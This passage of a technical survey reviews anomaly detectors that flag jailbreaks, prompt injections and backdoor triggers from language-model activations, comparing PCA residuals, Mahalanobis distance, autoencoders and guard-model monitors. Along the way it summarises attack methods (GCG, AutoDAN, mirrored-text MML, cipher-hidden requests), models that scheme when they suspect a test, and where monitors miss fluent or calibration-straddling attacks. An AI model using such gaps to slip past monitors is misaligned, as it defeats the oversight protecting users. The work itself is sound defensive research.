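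Llorente-Saguer concludes that a model represents harmful intent separately from its mechanism for refusing, because making the model unable to refuse hardly changed the AUROC. The base models, which had no safety training, scored slightly higher than the others.

### The residual implied by the angles

The reported angles allow a rough estimate of how well a plain residual would have done. With one component and no centring, the residual's share of an activation's squared length is the squared sine of the angle. The table gives this share and the cosine for the two base models' mean angles.

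| Model and prompts | Mean angle | Cosine | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, ordinary | 66.5° | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5, harmful | 103.8° | −0.24 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 104.2° | −0.25 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful | 77.8° | 0.21 | 0.955 |

In Qwen2.5, the ordinary and harmful prompts are 26 degrees apart, yet their residual shares are almost the same. The ordinary prompts are about 14 degrees to one side of a right angle and the harmful ones about 12 degrees to the other. Most of the separation is therefore in the sign of the cosine, which is lost because the residual share uses the squared cosine. In Qwen3.5, the groups are also on opposite sides of a right angle, but the ordinary prompts are further from it than the harmful ones, so some difference in the residual remains.

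These figures are only illustrative, because the squared sine of an average angle is not the average of the squared sines. We can make a somewhat better estimate from the reported standard deviations if we assume that the angles in each group are Gaussian. Ranking prompts by residual share would then give an AUROC of about 0.74 for Qwen3.5 and 0.58 for Qwen2.5. Under the same assumption, LatentBiopsy's own score would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on both models. The actual values were 0.964 and 0.959, so the assumption slightly overestimates the AUROC of that score.

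The estimate also cannot account for the lengths of the activations, which Llorente-Saguer does not report. A plain residual score would depend on them because it uses the residual's actual squared length. The estimate applies only to a single component without centring, and a centred subspace with dozens of components could behave differently. Still, the estimate shows that a high AUROC for the angle does not imply a high one for the residual, even though both come from the same component.

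Harmful prompts have larger angles than ordinary ones in Qwen3.5 and smaller angles in Qwen2.5, but this difference may arise only because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A direction and its exact opposite describe the same line, so PCA can return either one. Reversing the component for Qwen2.5 changes the harmful prompts' angle from 77.8° to 102.2° and the ordinary prompts' angle from 104.2° to 75.8°, which gives harmful prompts the larger angles in both models. Llorente-Saguer leaves the cause open but suggests that it may lie in the models' architecture or training data.

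### What the wording of the prompts could explain

AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, so LatentBiopsy has not been shown to work on jailbreaks. Even for plain requests, the detector may be responding to how the prompts are written. The angles of the AdvBench prompts had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely reason is that AdvBench prompts follow a narrow template, and calls this the study's main empirical limitation.

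The perfect result against XSTest supports the same conclusion. XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts were easier to distinguish from harmful requests than everyday instructions were, although one would expect them to be harder. AdvBench prompts are short commands, usually without a full stop, while XSTest prompts are questions. Since the detector reads the last token, it may partly be detecting the question mark, unless the same fixed text follows every prompt. The everyday instructions vary more in form, so some would resemble AdvBench's commands, which could explain the lower AUROC against them.

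The AUROC against XSTest was 1.000 at every layer of the Qwen3.5 models, but Mohammad and Bayazıt found almost no sign of harmfulness in roughly the first eight layers of a Llama model. The models and methods differ, but a prompt's form explains a perfect score in the first few layers more easily than its intent does. Rewriting the AdvBench commands as questions would be a simple way to test this.

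Llorente-Saguer also fitted the component and the Gaussian to harmful prompts, which is closer to what the malware studies did. Oddly, new harmful prompts then looked less typical of the harmful reference set than ordinary prompts did, so the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.95 only after Llorente-Saguer reversed the direction of its score. The harmful prompts had been tightly clustered when measured against the component for ordinary prompts, but a component fitted to harmful prompts lies along the direction in which they differ most from one another.

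Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same prompts used to report the results, which inflates them. This is a smaller concern because the AUROC against ordinary prompts varied by less than 0.08 across layers and never fell below 0.88, so the choice of layer cannot account for most of the performance. Llorente-Saguer did not test prompts written to evade the detector and calls this the most important open safety question.

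### Residuals from learned features

The largest relevant test, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), replaces the PCA subspace with a more flexible sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a small selection of learned features. For some of the paper's models, an activation of 4,096 numbers becomes a list of 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active at once.

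One of their detectors scores an input by how badly it can be rebuilt. It works as follows.

1. Convert about 206,000 safe examples into features and group them into clusters.
2. For each cluster, learn which features to keep, then make small adjustments to the autoencoder so that it rebuilds that cluster's activations well.
3. Assign a new input to the nearest cluster, rebuild its activation with that cluster's version of the autoencoder, and measure the length of the error.

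This method uses the same idea as the PCA residual, except that each cluster has its own reconstruction and the features need not be orthogonal. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.919. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 45% to 72% of unsafe examples, depending on the model. On the sixth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.794.

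These results are encouraging because the detector learned only from safe data and the models were reasonably large. But Chen and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the model's response. That activation can reflect what the model wrote as well as what the user asked, so the results may not carry over to a detector that has to act on the prompt before the model answers. The results are also averaged over three collections of hateful language, requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods, so they don't show whether the residual works better on fluent jailbreaks or on ones found by automated search.

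Chen and colleagues also used PCA to measure how varied the safe data were. For three of the models, 43 to 78 components were enough to explain 90% of the variance in the autoencoder's features. Within a typical cluster, about 20 were enough when only the features most often active there were used. This is some evidence that harmless text is not too varied for a small subspace, but it is not decisive, because the few strongest features can account for most of the variance while the differences between requests are in the rest.

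Autoencoders that are not sparse can also be used this way. One with only linear layers and a narrow middle does best by learning the same subspace as PCA, so a nonlinear autoencoder can be seen as a curved version of the PCA test. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained an autoencoder on safe inputs to models that read both text and images. Harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics were far from its training topics, but their anomaly scores were similar to those of other harmless inputs and well below those of attacks.

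### Fluent and machine-searched attacks compared

Of the studies that come near the residual test, only *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports PCA results separately for different kinds of jailbreak. Its detector, MTK, first reduces each prompt to a short list of ranks, so the paper does not apply PCA to activations.

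MTK uses 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts as reference points. None is a jailbreak, though 200 of the harmless ones were chosen because they sound malicious. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's activation, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. For example, if the three closest reference prompts are malicious and the fourth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has a rank of 4. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so each new prompt gets a list of 32 averages. These should be low at every layer for a harmless prompt and higher in at least some layers for a jailbreak.

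An anomaly detector fitted to the lists for harmless prompts then scores the new list. The default detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tried PCA and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the harmless examples. The table gives the AUROC on Llama2-7B for three attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, DrAttack breaks a request into pieces for the model to put back together, and GCG produces strings found by automated search.

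| Attack | PCA | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.865 | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| DrAttack | 0.806 | 0.878 | 0.959 |
| GCG | 0.770 | 0.856 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.938 |

PCA did worst on all three attacks. It also did worse on GCG's gibberish strings than on readable prompts, which is surprising for a detector of unusual inputs. The isolation forest did about equally well on both, so the lists of ranks evidently contain enough information to detect GCG, some of which PCA didn't use.

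Zhang and colleagues do not specify which PCA score they used. If it was the residual, Lakhina and colleagues' condition for detecting an anomaly suggests a possible reason. Some harmless prompts are further from the reference prompts than others, and their ranks may rise in many layers at once. PCA would then include this joint rise among its leading components. A jailbreak that raised the ranks in a similar pattern would stay mostly within the subspace those components span, so its residual would hardly change.

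### PCA as a preliminary step

Several other detectors reduce activations to a few dimensions and discard the residual. *SALLIE* (2026), for example, optionally uses PCA to compress the last token's activation at each layer, then compares a prompt with its nearest neighbours among labelled harmless and malicious examples. It fits the PCA to both classes together.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, used a method related to PCA that works on three-dimensional tables of numbers. They stacked the activations for every token of every prompt into one block and decomposed it into a small number of shared patterns. Each prompt then had one weight per pattern, and they trained ordinary classifiers on these weights. On GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, the best classifier had an F1 of 94.5%. It used the output of the attention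 step, in which a layer combines information from different tokens. Classifiers that used the output of the whole layer usually scored lower.

The test used only 240 prompts for GPT-J, and Kadali and Papalexakis call their findings preliminary. They seem to have decomposed all the prompts together before setting some aside for testing, so the test prompts helped shape the patterns. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) applies the same decomposition to more models, and also separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts by their position among the patterns rather than by what the patterns fail to reproduce.

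*Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) comes closer to showing which principal components an attack changes, though it studied small edits that make a classifier mislabel a text rather than jailbreaks. It fitted PCA to the classifier's internal vectors for unmodified texts, then compared the average coordinates of original and attacked texts along each component, in order of decreasing variance. The same comparison for jailbreaks would show how much of the change falls in the components that a residual test removes and how much in those it keeps.

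## Whether the signal lies outside the principal subspace: comparison with other distance scores

A residual test works only if hostile inputs differ from benign ones in directions outside the principal subspace, where benign inputs vary least. Researchers have tried several other distance scores on activations, often with some success, but those results do not show whether the signal lies outside the principal subspace. For example, the squared Mahalanobis distance is T² plus the whitened residual, so a jailbreak can raise it through either term.

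A signal outside the subspace can also be hard to detect because there are so many directions there. Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries, the subspace has 50 dimensions, and an attack shifts the activation by five standard deviations along a single direction. This adds 25 to T² if the direction is inside the subspace, or to the whitened residual if it is outside. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, T² has a standard deviation of 10 among benign inputs, while the whitened residual has one of about 90. T² would therefore detect a shift inside the subspace with an AUROC of about 0.93, but the whitened residual would detect one outside it with an AUROC of only about 0.58. The shift outside would have to be about 14 standard deviations to reach 0.93.

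### A score that favours low-variance coordinates

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) make the clearest claim in favour of low-variance directions. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, which presents their detector, LCF, they write that the most telling anomalies appear where clean inputs vary little.

1. Run the prompt through the model once and record the last token's activation at every layer.
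2. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
3. From each coordinate of this difference, subtract its mean over 200 clean examples, then divide by its standard deviation over the same examples. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
4. Standardise the layer scores in the same way, so that all layers are on a common scale.
5. Combine the layer scores into one Mahalanobis distance. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold intended to flag 10% of clean prompts.

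Step 3 gives a coordinate more weight the less it varies on clean prompts. But a principal direction can have low variance even when none of the coordinates do. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. They nearly always move together, so PCA finds a direction with a variance of 0.01. A shift of 0.5 in one coordinate and −0.5 in the other would add 50 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but only 0.5 to the square of LCF's layer score.

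With 200 examples and thousands of coordinates, Min and colleagues could not have estimated correlations between coordinates reliably, so scaling each coordinate separately was sensible. But this scaling makes LCF a different test from the PCA residual. We also cannot confirm from the detection rates that the signal lies in low-variance coordinates, because the detector always used the scaled score.

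On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of DAN jailbreaks, which use a role-play template, and 62% to 100% of milder role-play prompts. It flagged 65.5% to 99% of the strings that GCG finds by automated search. It also detected backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. Excluding two models that misbehaved even without the trigger, it missed 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs on average.

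The false-positive rate in the jailbreak tests was 13% to 22%, above the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clean examples. Another possible cause is that the examples used to set the threshold were also used to compute the means and standard deviations in step 3. For Gaussian data, the squared scaled coordinates of a new clean example would be about 2% larger on average than those of the original 200 examples, and this difference, though small, affects thousands of coordinates at once.

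Min and colleagues also tested 100 harmful requests with no disguise. LCF flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B but 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so on Qwen it may be responding to the request as much as to the jailbreak. The jailbreaks caused their largest anomalies in the first few layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual patterns of tokens. This seems plausible, since Mohammad and Bayazıt found little sign of harmfulness that early. If so, LCF may be less effective at detecting fluent reframing, which can use ordinary wording.

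The prompt injection tests show most clearly how much the benign inputs matter. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model has to process, such as an email. LCF flagged every injection made of ordinary text. It also flagged all the malicious code injected into emails. When the code was injected into programming questions, LCF flagged only 43% of it on Llama-3-8B, though it flagged 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues had calibrated LCF separately for emails and programming questions. Code presumably shifts the activations in directions that vary little among emails but a good deal among programming questions.

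### Models trained to answer in two ways

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied anomalies in how a model answers rather than strange prompts. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. They fitted each detector to easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then tested whether it could distinguish hard questions with names from Bob's group from hard questions with names from Alice's group, using only names absent from the fitting data.

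Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Johnston and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis distance measured only along the top principal components. Its results would bear directly on the residual test, but their summary of results lists only the full version.

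Indirect evidence comes from another score, which counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on the reference set. These features have no variance in the reference set, so the count resembles an extreme form of the residual. On Llama, it had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the full Mahalanobis distance, and the AUROCs of the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers. For these tasks, information outside the reference set's usual range was apparently enough to match a score that also uses position within that range.

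Another result is weak evidence for the opposite view. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations by the total variance, and no detector performed well when this ratio was below 0.01. If the groups had differed mainly in a very low-variance direction, Mahalanobis distance could have detected a much smaller gap. For example, a gap whose square is 0.5% of the total variance is about seven standard deviations if it lies in a direction with 0.01% of the variance. But Johnston and colleagues had few examples relative to the number of dimensions, so errors in the estimated covariance may have hidden such gaps.

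The task mattered far more than the choice of distance. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC on Llama was 0.89 to 0.97 for arithmetic tasks and 0.42 to 0.53 for the others. Llama had not learned the faulty behaviour on some of those other tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned the behaviour for questions about city populations and for judging sentiment, but even there the detectors did barely better than guessing, or no better. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, a progress report from the group behind the study, calls the results discouraging. It also reports that a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the data into a simple known distribution, only matched Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

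Access to unlabelled test data helped more than a new distance did. The quantum entropy score rescales the test data by the reference set's covariance, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the rescaled data vary most. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It can find a direction in which new inputs vary much more than the reference set does, whether or not that direction is in the principal subspace. However, it needs a batch of test inputs, so it cannot score the first unusual prompt when it arrives.

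*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses changes in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, instead of distances between activations. The method makes small changes to the model's parameters and flags inputs whose loss does not rise and fall with the loss on any trusted input. The paper reports near-perfect detection on language models.

### Distances as a supplement to a guard model

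A distance score does not have to work alone. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, added distances to a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a deliberately narrow training set and seven test sets of failures that it excludes, such as jailbreaks, insecure code and extreme flattery. The combined score is

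guard score + λ × anomaly score

where the weight λ is as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor catches. Two of the anomaly scores they tried are relevant here. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-token activation in its final layer. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

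With Gemma 2 9B and a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard model alone had an average recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) of 38.8% over eight test sets, the seven unfamiliar ones and one of familiar unsafe conversations. Adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45.7%, while adding only Mahalanobis distance raised it to 44.8% and adding only perplexity raised it to 43.1%. On the seven unfamiliar sets, adding both scores raised the average from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall on jailbreaks rose much more, from 46.3% to 70.0%. Across six models, adding both scores raised the eight-set average by 0.4 to 7.5 points. The gain was smallest on Gemma 2 27B, where Mahalanobis distance did better without perplexity.

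Much of the benefit seems to depend on the guard model's training. When Feng and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance in the original Gemma model, average recall over the eight sets was 39.4%, only 0.6 points higher than with the guard model alone. The guard model was trained on labelled unsafe conversations, which probably made its activations better at separating safe from unsafe content. This is evidence against using a one-class test on an ordinary model's activations, at least at the layer they used.

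Feng and colleagues also plotted the principal components of the activations from the Qwen2.5-32B guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Adding Mahalanobis distance produced larger relative gains on test sets further from this line. This looks like evidence for a signal in the residual of a one-component subspace.

But relative gains are misleading when the starting point is close to zero. Recall on insecure code, one of the sets furthest from the line, rose from 0% to 3.2%, so the monitor still missed almost all of it. The limit on λ may be partly responsible, because it restricts how much even a very large distance can add to the combined score. In percentage points, recall rose more for jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and for scheming, in which a model behaves differently because it suspects a test, from 24.8% to 43.4%.

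*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites another benchmark, MAAD, on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. MAAD is probably an earlier version of MOOD, so its result should not count as independent support.

### What labelled attacks add

All these distances measure how unusual an input is, but not in which direction. Labelled attacks can supply that direction. A contrastive detector scores an input by its distance to harmless examples minus its distance to known attacks, so a high score means the input is closer to the attacks.

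The three-dimensional example used earlier shows the difference. Its harmless inputs have their mean at the origin and variances of 9, 4 and 0.25 along the three axes. Suppose that known attacks have the same variances but their mean is at (6, 0, 0). For an input whose first coordinate is y₁, the difference between the two squared Mahalanobis distances is

y₁²/9 − (y₁ − 6)²/9 = (4/3)y₁ − 4

The other two coordinates cancel. Point A, at (6, 0, 0), scores 4 and point B, at (0, 0, 1.5), scores −4. The residual from the plane of the first two axes reverses the order, with 0 for A and 2.25 for B. Labelled attacks therefore let a detector use a signal inside the principal subspace, which the residual test cannot detect. But if B were a new kind of attack, the contrastive detector would miss it.

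Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), a detector for models that read both text and images, applies this idea. One version uses Mahalanobis distances and another, RCS-KCD, uses nearest neighbours. According to Derya and Sunar, its developers report that it outperforms JailDAM, an autoencoder detector that models only benign inputs.

The detector in *SALLIE* uses labels even more simply. At each layer, it calculates the share of the new input's nearest neighbours that are malicious, then averages these shares over a range of layers. Its reference set has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, covering jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images.

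On Phi-3.5, SALLIE had an F1 of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on text. RCS-KCD had a higher F1 but apparently flagged 32% of the harmless text inputs. These false alarms had less effect on F1 because the test set contained more malicious inputs than harmless ones. On balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, SALLIE did better on all three models in the comparison. The thresholds were supposed to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, so using labelled attacks evidently did not solve the problem of harmless inputs that differ from those used for calibration.

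Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, which uses labelled examples to train a separate classifier for each model and type of attack. The comparison gives some idea of how much labels help. LLMScan's average AUROC on jailbreaks appears to have been 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan also took 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

### Unsupervised scores on the same activations

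Chen and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of scores fitted to safe data. Besides the detectors based on sparse autoencoders, they tested five standard methods on the same activations from the end of the model's response. Three are Mahalanobis distance, the one-class support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as several overlapping Gaussian clusters. The other two are deep one-class methods, which train a network to place safe examples close to one chosen point (Deep SVDD) or to one of several (CVDD), then measure how far a new example falls from the chosen point or points.

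The table includes their results, averaged over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Figures from different studies are not comparable, because the models, attacks and benign inputs differ.

| Study | Score | Reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Scaled changes between layers (LCF) | 200 clean examples | 65.5–99% of GCG jailbreaks caught, with 13–22% false positives in the jailbreak tests |
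| Johnston and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | Easy questions, correct answers | AUROC 0.816 on Mistral, 0.741 on Llama |
| Johnston and colleagues | Local outlier factor | Same | AUROC 0.846 on Mistral, 0.762 on Llama |
| Feng and colleagues | Guard model alone | Labelled safe and unsafe conversations | Average of 38.8% caught over eight test sets, one of them familiar, at 1% false positives |
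| Feng and colleagues | Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | Same, with only safe conversations for the two anomaly scores | Average of 45.7% caught over the same eight sets at 1% false positives |
| *SALLIE* | Share of malicious neighbours | About 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples | F1 0.87, with 0.5% false positives on text |
| Chen and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | About 206,000 safe examples | AUROC 0.893; 48% caught at 5% false positives |
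| Chen and colleagues | Gaussian mixture | Same | AUROC 0.903; 61% caught |
| Chen and colleagues | One-class support vector machine | Same | AUROC 0.858; 44% caught |
| Chen and colleagues | Deep SVDD | Same | AUROC 0.491; 6% caught |
| Chen and colleagues | CVDD | Same | AUROC 0.692; 38% caught |
| Chen and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction error | Same | AUROC 0.909; 62% caught |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear probe | Labelled safe and unsafe examples | AUROC 0.986; 94% caught |

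Mahalanobis distance did well here, but the version that Chen and colleagues used blends T² with the residual. Before inverting the covariance matrix, they added a constant c to the variance in every direction, so the squared distance becomes

y₁²/(λ₁ + c) + … + yₚ²/(λₚ + c)

Directions with variance far above c are scaled almost as usual. Those with variance far below c all get a weight of about 1/c, so together they contribute roughly their plain residual divided by c. The resulting score is close to Moghaddam and Pentland's T² + Q/ρ, and its AUROC does not show how much each term contributed.

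The Gaussian mixture did slightly better on average than Mahalanobis distance, although each of its clusters treats the coordinates as uncorrelated. It therefore makes no direct use of low-variance combinations of coordinates, which a full covariance matrix can reveal. This suggests that those combinations were not essential, though using several clusters may have compensated for ignoring them. The results also differed greatly between models. On GPT-oss-20B, the mixture scored 0.925 and Mahalanobis distance 0.843, but on Gemma 4 26B the mixture scored 0.861 and Mahalanobis distance 0.901.

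At a 5% false-positive rate, the linear probe caught about 1.5 times as many unsafe examples as the best one-class score, which shows that the activations contained much more usable information than any of the one-class scores extracted. Deep SVDD did no better than guessing on average, perhaps because a network can bring safe examples together by discarding the information that distinguishes them from unsafe ones.

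Another of Chen and colleagues' detectors does something close to discarding the residual. It keeps only the sparse-autoencoder features that are most often active on safe data, then measures an input's distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples. Features that are rarely active on safe data usually have low variance there, so they are roughly the directions a residual test would rely on. Removing them raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. On the other four models, the AUROC changed by at most 0.014. Llorente-Saguer's detector similarly did best with only ten leading dimensions.

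This seems to contradict Johnston and colleagues' finding that counting never-active features worked as well as Mahalanobis distance. But their reference sets contained narrow, similar questions, so a new feature was more likely to be informative. Chen and colleagues' safe data ranged from mathematics to ordinary instructions, and without the restriction their distance summed differences over 16,384 features. Some rare features may well have carried a signal, but the sum would also have included noise from all the others.

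## Unusual inputs, harmful inputs and false alarms

A residual test fitted to ordinary prompts measures how much a new prompt differs from them, not whether it is harmful. In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) fitted one-class support vector machines to two small models' activations on 20 texts about AI, to detect when a conversation left that topic. A harmless request for a margarita recipe therefore counted as an anomaly. Pan reports good results at several layers, though the test had only ten prompts on the topic and ten off it. Flagging the recipe was correct for Pan's purpose, but a jailbreak detector fitted to the same texts would probably flag it too, and that would be a false alarm.

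### Four hard cases

Suppose the reference set consists mostly of everyday requests in English, and someone asks a harmless question in Welsh. The residual will probably be large, even if the reference set includes a little Welsh. If Welsh prompts make up a share s of the reference set, and their activations lie a distance d from the rest in a direction along which prompts otherwise do not vary, they add a variance of s(1 − s)d² in that direction. With d² = 500, this variance is about 0.5 if one prompt in 1,000 is Welsh and about 24 if 5% are. If the weakest component that the detector keeps has a variance of 5, the detector drops the Welsh direction in the first case and keeps it in the second. Dropping it adds almost 500 to the residual of every Welsh prompt, so false alarms would repeatedly affect the same group of users. The effect may be smaller at layers where the model represents meaning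 similarly across languages.

It is harder to predict whether a long code file would have a large residual. Code is common enough that a realistic reference set would contain plenty of it, and the leading components might well include a direction that separates code from prose. Min and colleagues' detector, for example, detected malicious code much more reliably among emails than among programming questions. The file's length could still produce a large residual if few reference prompts are as long. A file can also have a large residual because it is code, whatever the code does.

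An innocent cipher puzzle is probably the worst case. A puzzle fan can hide a riddle with the same cipher that an attacker uses to hide a harmful request. Decoding affects the activations the same way in both cases, so both prompts should have large residuals if ciphers are rare in the reference set. Adding puzzles to the reference set would lower both residuals. The difference between the hidden messages may also affect the residuals, but the cipher's effect could easily be much larger.

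Finally, someone might ask in everyday words how to read a partner's messages without being noticed. The grammar and vocabulary are ordinary, and many harmless questions concern phones and relationships. A residual test would probably not flag this prompt unless its harmfulness shifts the activation far outside the principal subspace. The model may refuse such a plain request anyway, but a fluent jailbreak could avoid both detection and refusal.

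### An autoencoder that tolerated unfamiliar topics

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* provides the best evidence that a reconstruction test need not flag every unfamiliar prompt.

1. At each layer, train a linear classifier to estimate from the last token's activation how likely the input is to be unsafe. The training data are 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, with no jailbreaks.
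2. Keep the layers where the classifier is right on at least 90% of validation examples. Each input becomes a short list of probabilities, one per layer.
3. Train an autoencoder to rebuild these lists for 320 safe inputs.
4. Score a new input by the squared error of its rebuilt list.

The average AUROC over six kinds of attack was between 0.971 and 0.984 on three models. The researchers then scored harmless questions from MMMU, a collection of university-level problems. The table gives their average scores alongside those of harmless inputs from MM-Vet2, a general test of vision-language models. The last column gives the threshold for flagging an input.

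| Model | MM-Vet2 | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Attacks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.480–0.897 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.382–0.834 | 0.335 |
| CogVLM | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.225–0.539 | 0.207 |

The reported averages and standard deviations allow only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If the scores were Gaussian, the thresholds would flag about 1% to 5% of the mathematics questions, which had the highest average scores of the three subjects.

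The classifiers are probably a large part of why this works. A question about painting may have very unfamiliar activations, but it should do little to raise the classifiers' estimates of danger, and the autoencoder receives only those estimates. When the researchers removed the classifiers and used raw activations, performance fell further than in any of their other ablations. That variant is closer to the PCA residual test, which suggests that the test may also perform poorly. However, the variant had a harder task because it joined the activations from all layers. With 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, an autoencoder would have to model roughly 131,000 numbers per input from 320 examples.

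MMMU is also a fairly easy test of novelty, because its exam questions about art and mathematics are unfamiliar but do not look much like attacks. The results do not show how the detector would handle rare languages, ciphers or questions about computer security.

The threshold is a serious limitation. It is the 90th percentile of the scores of about 100 held-out MM-Vet2 inputs, so it should flag about one in ten harmless inputs of that kind. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught on average 49% of attacks on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught no MML attacks on any of the three models. These attacks hide a request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words, which the model has to put back together.

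The AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.965. At the 90th-percentile threshold, the F1 was 0.955, which is only possible if the detector caught at least 91% of the attacks. Most MML scores must therefore lie between the two thresholds, above about 90% of harmless inputs but below the most unusual 1%. One harmless input that outscored an MML attack was a picture with a request for Python code to draw a similar figure.

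### JailDAM and its single source of harmless inputs

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses reconstruction error, but does not need the protected model's activations. GPT-4o wrote 40 short concepts for each category of harm, and CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors, encoded them. JailDAM measures a new input's similarity to every concept, and an autoencoder trained on harmless inputs reconstructs this list of similarities. JailDAM treats a large error as a sign of harm, although it shows only that the pattern of similarities differs from those in the autoencoder's training data.

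JailDAM also changes its concepts while in use. It can replace the least-used concept with the part of a new input that the most similar concepts don't account for, which is a kind of residual. In an ablation, these updates raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the attack collection.

The overall AUROC was 0.955, but every harmless test input came from one collection, MM-Vet, which seems to have supplied the training inputs as well. If so, the harmless test inputs resembled the training data and the attacks did not, so a detector that only measured novelty could have done very well. The updates may also work less well in practice. The tests seem to have contained more attacks than harmless inputs, but most new patterns in real traffic would be harmless, and over time they could fill the bank of supposedly unsafe concepts.

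### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile prompts with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of a million prompts, it flags 900 of the 1,000 hostile ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900/50,850, or 1.8%.

| False-positive rate | Hostile prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
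|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

Even at a 0.1% false-positive rate, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. The table also assumes 90% recall throughout, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers recall. The *Learning to Detect* autoencoder had 49% recall on LLaVA at a 1% false-positive rate, which would reduce precision from 8.3% to about 4.6%.

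The rate of hostile prompts varies from service to service. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives one indication from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A search of prompts that were supposed to be harmless found 54 jailbreaks, leaving 19,650 harmless prompts. That is about 2.7 jailbreaks per 1,000 prompts, although the search may have missed some. At this rate, the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 4.7%.

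A detector with low precision can still be useful if a flag only triggers a closer look. In the first example, the flagged prompts are 18 times as likely to be hostile as the average prompt, and there are only about 51,000 of them to check. A second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise precision to about 24%. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because if one detector wrongly flags a Welsh prompt or a cipher puzzle, the other may well flag it too.

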